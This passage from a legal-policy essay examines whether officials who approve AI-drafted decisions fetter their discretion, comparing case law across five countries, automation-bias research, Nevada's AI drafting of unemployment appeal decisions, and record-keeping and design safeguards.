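Officials could be more or less careful than the people in these experiments. They could be more careful because they are legally responsible for what they sign and a wrong decision can separate a family or return someone to danger, whereas a doctor in a simulation knows that no patient will suffer. They could be less careful because an official may see thousands of drafts from the same tool and find that nearly all of them are good, while the simulation lasted for 18 messages and the debt experiment for 12 cases. Dratsch and colleagues needed only ten correct suggestions to establish a system's credibility.

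Many of the drafts and suggestions also came from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or contained errors that researchers had inserted deliberately. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but that changes the results for applicants more than the legal question. In the patient-message simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty and the doctors missed two-thirds of those, so about 15 in every 100 replies would have gone out with an error. If a better tool made a mistake in one draft in 100 and reviewers missed every mistake, only one reply in 100 would go out with an error. Recipients would be much better off, even though the reviewers had stopped checking. But a court deciding whether an official had fettered a discretion would still ask whether the official had made a choice.

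Authorities may feel little public pressure to find out what reviewers notice. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human's, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, the difference shrank but did not disappear. If a reviewer's presence satisfies most people, an authority can gain their trust without giving the reviewer enough time to do the job.

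Even a perfect experiment on officials could not establish what happened in one applicant's case. Suppose that in 1,000 similar cases, reviewers would overlook a particular fact 200 times without a draft and 350 times with one. If the draft never helps anybody notice the fact, it causes 150 of the 350 oversights. An applicant whose reviewer used a draft and overlooked the fact could show only a 43% chance that the draft was responsible. That is below the usual civil standard of more likely than not, even though drafts increased oversights by 75%.

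The real chance could be higher, because a draft may help some reviewers and mislead others. If drafts caused 250 reviewers to overlook the fact and 100 others to notice it, the totals would be the same, but the chance that the draft caused a given oversight would be 71%. Because an average doesn't show how many reviewers were misled, an authority cannot answer a complaint about one refusal by proving that its tool makes reviewers more accurate overall. CORA improved the doctors' average considerably but led some of them to give up correct answers. Chanda and colleagues could identify those answers only because each doctor had recorded an answer before seeing CORA's.

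## How the cases compare, and what they mean for AI templates

Experiments can show that drafts mislead some reviewers, but an applicant challenging a single decision must identify a legal rule the reviewer broke and provide evidence of the breach. Courts in the five countries have asked different questions about prepared text, so the same conduct can be unlawful in one country and hard to challenge in another.

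### The legal tests by country

| Country and subject | What the challenger must show | Evidence that counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: policies | The official treated a policy or practice as settling the case | Against the Home Office in *Hippolyte*, its own letter; for the councils in *Sharma*, successful appeals | Hippolyte won a new decision; the councils won |
| Canada: guidelines | The official relied on a policy alone, or used guidance as a legal test | The officer's reasons in *Kanthasamy* | The court held the refusal unreasonable |
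| Canada: visa refusals | The reasons fail to deal with important evidence | A comparison of the reasons with the study plan in *Mehrara* | A different officer decides again, though the fettering claim failed |
| Canada: arbitration in Quebec | The arbitrator seriously breached the agreed procedure | Five sources that nobody could find | The court set the award aside |
| United States: agency guidance | The agency made a binding rule without public consultation | Approval figures and mandatory procedures in *Texas v. United States* | The court halted the programme before trial |
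| United States: disability benefits | The judge's reasons do not support the finding | Gaps around the stock sentence in *Bjornson* | The agency must decide again, unless other reasons fill the gap |
| Australia: ministers' decisions | The minister did not actively consider what he had to consider | What reached the minister in *Tickner*; email times in *Carrascalao* | The courts set the decisions aside |
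| Australia: a generated letter | An official had reached the conclusion that the letter expressed | The officer's testimony in *Pintarich* that he had not read it | The taxpayer lost |
| South Africa: judgments | A machine made the decision (one judge's view, which does not bind later courts) | Twelve citation errors in *FJL v TGO* | The order stood |

Two hypothetical reviewers show how much the choice of test matters. Anna spends an hour on a file and writes careful reasons, but she believes she must keep whatever outcome the draft proposes. Ben is willing to depart from a draft, but he approves this one after 30 seconds. In England, Anna has fettered her discretion and Ben probably has not. An Australian court that followed *Carrascalao* might well set Ben's decision aside, while a log of Anna's hour would help her employer defend her decision. An American court that examined Anna's reasons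 as in *Bjornson* would find nothing wrong with them.

Australian law also has a rule against fettering, so Anna's decision could be challenged there. But her applicant would need evidence of what she believed, and such evidence is rare. Most of the successful challengers relied on something an official had written for another purpose, such as a letter, a set of reasons or an email. The court in *Texas v. United States* was the only one to infer a lack of discretion largely from statistics and procedures, and its ruling was preliminary.

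### What the template controlled

If a screen offers no way to record a lawful outcome, a court can see the restriction from the screen itself. The trial judge in *Texas v. United States* noted that officers would have no option to grant DAPA to anyone who failed a criterion. The single set of draft reasons in *Carrascalao* was a weaker restriction, because the minister could have asked for others. An authority can reply that its officials were free to reach the missing outcome another way, such as by writing their own letter. *British Oxygen* suggests that this reply will succeed if officials really listened to people who asked for an exception.

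Other templates leave every outcome open but change how the reviewer reasons. In *Kanthasamy*, the officer asked whether each hardship fitted three adjectives from a guideline, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that she had fettered her discretion. In *Bjornson*, a stock sentence put the conclusion before the evidence, but the disability judge had no discretion to fetter, so the court based its decision on the weakness of his reasons. *Kanthasamy* is therefore the better authority for challenging a draft that leads the reviewer to the wrong question, provided that the law gives the reviewer a choice.

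When a tool controls what information a reviewer sees, as the Home Office's asylum summaries can, fettering is usually the wrong complaint. The applicant should argue that the reviewer overlooked relevant material, as in *Tickner*, or got a fact wrong, as in Kémy Adé's case. The exception is when an office never lets reviewers look at the material behind the summary, because that comes close to the refusal to hear applications that Lord Justice Bankes described in *Kynoch*.

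Some systems allow a different decision but make it harder to reach. *Lavender* is an extreme example, because the housing minister would grant permission only if another minister dropped his objection. In *Thamotharem*, the trial judge thought that pressure to comply had helped to fetter asylum members' discretion, but the appeal court found no proof that members had given in to it. It is therefore hard to base a claim on this difficulty alone, although it may be the strongest influence a drafting tool has. Suppose a reviewer must finish 20 cases in a seven-hour day, or one every 21 minutes. If approving a draft takes 10 minutes and rewriting it takes an hour, each rewrite uses almost three cases' worth of time. She has time for a few rewrites, but she has a reason to avoid the fourth or fifth even if nobody has told her to follow the draft.

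### Is "fettering" the right label?

Kazim and Tomlinson suggested that an official who unreflectively follows an automated prompt could be fettering a discretion. Yee-Fui Ng takes a similar view in her book on automated government, which she says she wrote because of scandals that had harmed hundreds of thousands of people (Ng 2025, *Combatting the Code book forum*). Pasquale quotes her as saying that the fettering doctrine does not exist in American law. He wants courts to revive the rules that require officials to think actively about each case, so that no tool's output controls the decision.

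*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, by Zerilli and colleagues, warns that officials who succumb to automation bias risk either fettering their discretion or improperly delegating it. According to the abstract, they fetter it if the algorithm was built in-house and delegate it if an outside developer built it. But a reviewer who thinks that a draft binds her makes the same mistake whoever wrote the program. Many tools also combine an outside company's model with the authority's own instructions, so it would be hard to say which error she had made.

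An unwritten practice can fetter discretion, though it is harder to prove than a stated one. So an authority's objection that it never adopted the template as a policy would be weak. Nobody at the Home Office had adopted a policy of refusing all exceptions to the Windrush Scheme, and the Canadian guidelines in *Kanthasamy* were expressly not binding. In both cases, the way officials treated the text was enough to fetter their discretion.

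The reviewer's ability to edit the draft is not a complete answer to a claim of fettering. Home Office officials could have written Hippolyte a different letter, and they still fettered the discretion. Evidence that reviewers do depart from the template on the point in dispute helps an authority. Some Canadian asylum members had departed from the standard order of questioning, and this was part of why a judge upheld the guideline before *Thamotharem* reached the appeal court.

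The most persuasive objection is that other grounds of judicial review already catch most of these errors. Mehrara won because the officer's reasons ignored her study plan, and the court did not need to find that Chinook had controlled the officer. Kazim and Tomlinson make a distinction that supports this objection. If an official misses a relevant consideration, the applicant can usually see the omission and rely on it without proving automation bias. But if software flags cases as high risk and every flagged case ends in refusal, the court may have to decide whether officials have become too dependent on the flag, which is much harder to prove.

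Anna's decision shows what the other grounds can miss. Her draft mentions every relevant fact, and her reasons are clear. English law lets an official give a relevant fact no weight if that is rational, so her applicant cannot complain merely that she gave the family ties none. Her mistake was that she never chose how much weight to give them. She did not act under dictation either, if the belief was her own. Fettering is the natural description of this mistake, and proving it makes a fresh decision more likely in both England and Canada.

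The fettering label therefore fits a fairly small group of cases, in which the law gives the reviewer a choice and the reviewer treats the draft as settling it. *Mehrara* is consistent with this, since Justice Battista rejected the fettering claim for lack of evidence and did not say that a drafting aid could never fetter a reviewer.

### Lord Sales's lectures

Lord Sales, who co-wrote the Supreme Court's judgment in *R (A)*, discussed the question in two lectures in 2025. In one, *AI and Public Law*, he worried that officials exercising a discretion might routinely rely on an algorithm's result without thinking. He thought the rule against fettering might limit AI to helping with decisions, for example by raising "red flags" for an official to examine. In his view, an authority could use such help lawfully if the human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence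 to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data.

These conditions closely resemble the data protection regulator's guidance on human reviewers. Anna would fail the first, because she oversees everything except the outcome. The last condition could be stricter than existing English law, which lets officials rely on a summary if it contains every material fact. Sales presented the conditions as circumstances in which using AI could be lawful, so failing one does not necessarily make a decision unlawful. The lecture also does not bind any court.

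Sales described automated systems as applying rigid criteria or a single statistical model to every case. That is less true of language models, which can draft an argument for an exception when an applicant's circumstances are unusual. But his warning still applies to officials who use them. He said that someone could always present relevant factors for which the algorithm was not trained, and that the human must not refuse to consider them.

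He also valued consistency. If an authority has a policy for deciding applications, an applicant may have a right to have it applied. A reviewer who departs from a draft because she dislikes the applicant is therefore no better than one who never departs. In the other lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), Sales discussed *Bridges*, a case about live facial recognition in South Wales. The Court of Appeal held that the legal framework left individual police officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The police had also failed to check whether the software was biased, and an authority that buys a drafting tool could make the same mistake.

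The same lecture discusses *Johnson*, a challenge to an inflexible rule that succeeded on a ground other than fettering. The Universal Credit regulations counted wages by the date a person received them, which made the calculation easy to automate. People whose payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday could receive two months' wages in one assessment period and lose much of their benefit. Officials had no discretion over the dates, so there was none to fetter. The Court of Appeal instead held that the arrangement was irrational.

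Sales's most useful suggestion for claimants is that, where there are signs of a systemic problem, courts might require the authority to explain how its system works, because the authority has the information. He would also prefer public bodies to disclose relevant facts before a claim over an automated decision begins, and courts to extend the usual three-month time limit more readily. Yet he repeated a warning from *R (A)* that courts are poorly equipped to use statistics to decide whether a risk of unfairness is acceptable. His suggestion and the warning are compatible if courts treat statistics as a reason to demand an explanation, then decide the case on that explanation and the records behind it.

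### Nevada's unemployment appeals

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee hears the evidence and writes a decision. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported in 2024 that writing the decision took three hours on average after the hearing. The employment department planned to give the transcript to a Google system that could produce a ruling within five minutes, and an employee would then check it.

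Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the planned procedure. The tool retrieves Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals from a database, analyses the transcript and documents, and recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. If the referee agrees, they sign and issue the decision. If they disagree, they revise it, and the department investigates the discrepancy.

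The five minutes originally left little time for checking. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reported the department's IT administrator as saying that the tool took two minutes to draft a decision and the referee could spend another three to five minutes checking it. By March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that a spokesperson estimated 10 to 30 minutes for human review. The simplest appeals took only 10 minutes without AI, so the tool could make some of them slower. That is a reason to decide those appeals without the tool, not to shorten the review.

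It is unclear when the tool came into use. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for an award, says that the tool had already cut turnaround by up to 75%, which would reduce three hours to 45 minutes, not five minutes. But in March 2026 the department was still planning to introduce the tool "in the coming weeks", after accuracy problems had delayed it, so the earlier figures may have come from tests on old appeals. Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reported in September that the department had begun using AI in appeals. StateScoop's *Nevada is using AI to prescreen unemployment claims* reports a 30-fold increase in speed and 99.99% accuracy, but it describes claim screening and may concern a different system.

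The department has some safeguards. A referee must approve every ruling, two state employees take part in the process, and a committee is supposed to meet quarterly to look for invented facts and bias. The contract requires at least 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the state wants a somewhat higher rate. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. Department director Christopher Sewell said both faults had been fixed. Claimants do not have to consent to the tool's use. According to Nevada Current, nobody has reviewed where the system has failed or whether automation bias has occurred, and state senator Dina Neal wants legislation on AI oversight in the session that begins in February 2027.

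A Nevada claimant could not easily argue fettering because, if Ng is right, American law has no such doctrine. A referee also mainly decides whether someone qualifies for benefits, which is closer to a disability judge's task than to exercising open discretion. Pasquale points out, though, that the law contains ambiguous terms and judgment calls. The other tests still help identify what could go wrong.

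A short review is less worrying if the referee who signs the decision also conducted the hearing, because the referee may remember the witnesses and already have a view. The minister in *Carrascalao* had only papers he had just received. If a different employee checks the draft, ten minutes may not be enough to read the transcript, let alone decide who was telling the truth. A Nevada Legal Services lawyer told Gizmodo that a court reviewing the decision cannot substitute its own judgment on questions of fact, so the check matters more because the courts may not correct an invented fact that a referee accepts. A British asylum claimant can usually give the story again to a tribunal judge.

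It is unclear from the published accounts whether the department investigates disagreements to find out why the software was wrong or to question the referees. Referees who disagree help improve the software in the first case, but if managers ask them to defend themselves, approval becomes the easier choice, much as Justice Blanchard feared in *Thamotharem*. Even an investigation focused on the software would miss the errors that referees accept, because agreement triggers no inquiry. The department could remove this imbalance by also investigating a random sample of approved drafts.

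Disagreements should be fairly common if the tool only just meets its contract. A referee who caught every error would agree with 50 drafts in a row only about 0.5% of the time if the tool were 90% accurate (0.9^50), and about 22% of the time if it were 97% accurate. A long run of approvals is therefore suspicious only if someone independent of the referees has measured how often the drafts are wrong.

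### A worked example

In an invented example, an office has discretion to make exceptions to its rules on housing grants. Its AI tool drafts 1,000 decisions in a year, and reviewers change 10 of them before issuing them. Auditors later find that 80 of the original drafts were wrong. At least 70 wrong decisions therefore went out, and more did if some of the changes were to drafts that had been right. The drafts were 92% accurate, which would satisfy Nevada's contract even though reviewers caught at most one error in eight.

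This is good evidence of weak checking, but not of closed minds. The reviewers may have been willing to change any draft but missed the errors in these. If most of the 70 errors were misread incomes, the applicants should complain about mistakes of fact. The 99% approval rate adds little, since a perfect reviewer would have approved 92% of the drafts.

Suppose the auditors sort the 80 errors and find that 60 involved facts and 20 were refusals in which the facts were right but the applicant had a strong case for an exception. All 10 corrections were to the factual errors. Careless but open-minded reviewers could easily produce this pattern, because a wrong income is much easier to notice than a missing exception. The pattern would look suspicious if corrections fell at random among the 80 errors, since the chance of none falling among those 20 would then be about 5%.

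The office's other records could distinguish between the two explanations. The auditors should begin with the 20 applicants who deserved an exception and find out which of them asked for one. If a reviewer never opened the applicant's letter, she probably overlooked the request. If she opened the letter, wrote "good case, but the system says refuse" and approved the draft, she fettered her judgment by treating the draft as final. A manager's message telling staff not to change outcomes would be even stronger evidence of fettering, because it would apply to everyone who received it.

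Records can also suggest that reviewers were not fettered. A note that reads "considered an exception, but her sister can house her" would be evidence of a choice, even if the auditors disagree with it. So would cases outside the 80 in which reviewers granted exceptions that the tool had not proposed. This example has none, because all 10 changes corrected facts, and on Sales's approach a court could reasonably ask the office to explain their absence. If the office had deleted the notes and drafts, the court might draw an inference against it, depending on why it deleted them and whether anyone had already asked for them.

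### Design choices

A tool for discretionary decisions should let the reviewer record any lawful outcome and explain it in free text. Free text can also become boilerplate, particularly if the tool fills it in. Before the draft appears, an office could ask the reviewer to write one sentence on whether to make an exception. This would take less time than writing the whole decision and would record what she thought. Where the law allows only one outcome, the tool can safely offer only that outcome, but the reviewer still needs a way to correct the facts.

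Each statement in the draft should link to the page it came from. The tool should also list unused documents and pages, since links cannot reveal an omission. Such a list might have exposed Nevada's problem with unread documents sooner. Checking should be easy because Lyell and Coiera found, as Kazim and Tomlinson report, that people with a single task could still rely too much on a machine, especially when its output was hard to verify. Later research found that too little mental effort can also increase reliance, which is a reason not to reduce a reviewer's whole job to pressing "approve". In another experiment Kazim and Tomlinson describe, people who learned why a tool might make mistakes trusted it more, even when they should not have, so a standard warning about AI errors is a poor substitute for a link to the evidence.

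A reviewer who departs from a draft should face no extra burden beyond writing a different decision. If a departure needs a written reason, an approval should need one too. Managers should allow time for rewriting when they set targets, and should not treat a high rate of departures as poor performance unless the departures were wrong. Reviewers who cannot change the underlying policy also need a simple way to send an argument about it to somebody who can.

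The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net?* reports proposals for tools that track their own performance and for independent reviews, perhaps by universities at low cost. An outside reviewer can measure how many drafts are wrong without relying on the people who approved them, but finding out whether those people thought about each case is harder. Pasquale reports that the legal scholar Adam Samaha has doubts about "thoughtfulness audits" because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, audits cost money, and the people who want them often lack the power to impose them. An audit of drafts, edits and refused exceptions avoids some of these difficulties because it checks for particular choices instead of trying to measure thought in general.

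This is possible only if the office keeps the original draft, the reviewer's changes and notes, and the tool's sources and instructions. These records contain personal information, so there is a case for deleting them eventually. Canada's immigration department deletes Chinook's working notes every day, which is far too soon for an applicant who has not yet received the refusal. In England a claimant normally has up to three months to apply for judicial review, and courts can extend that time, so an office should keep the drafts for well over three months.
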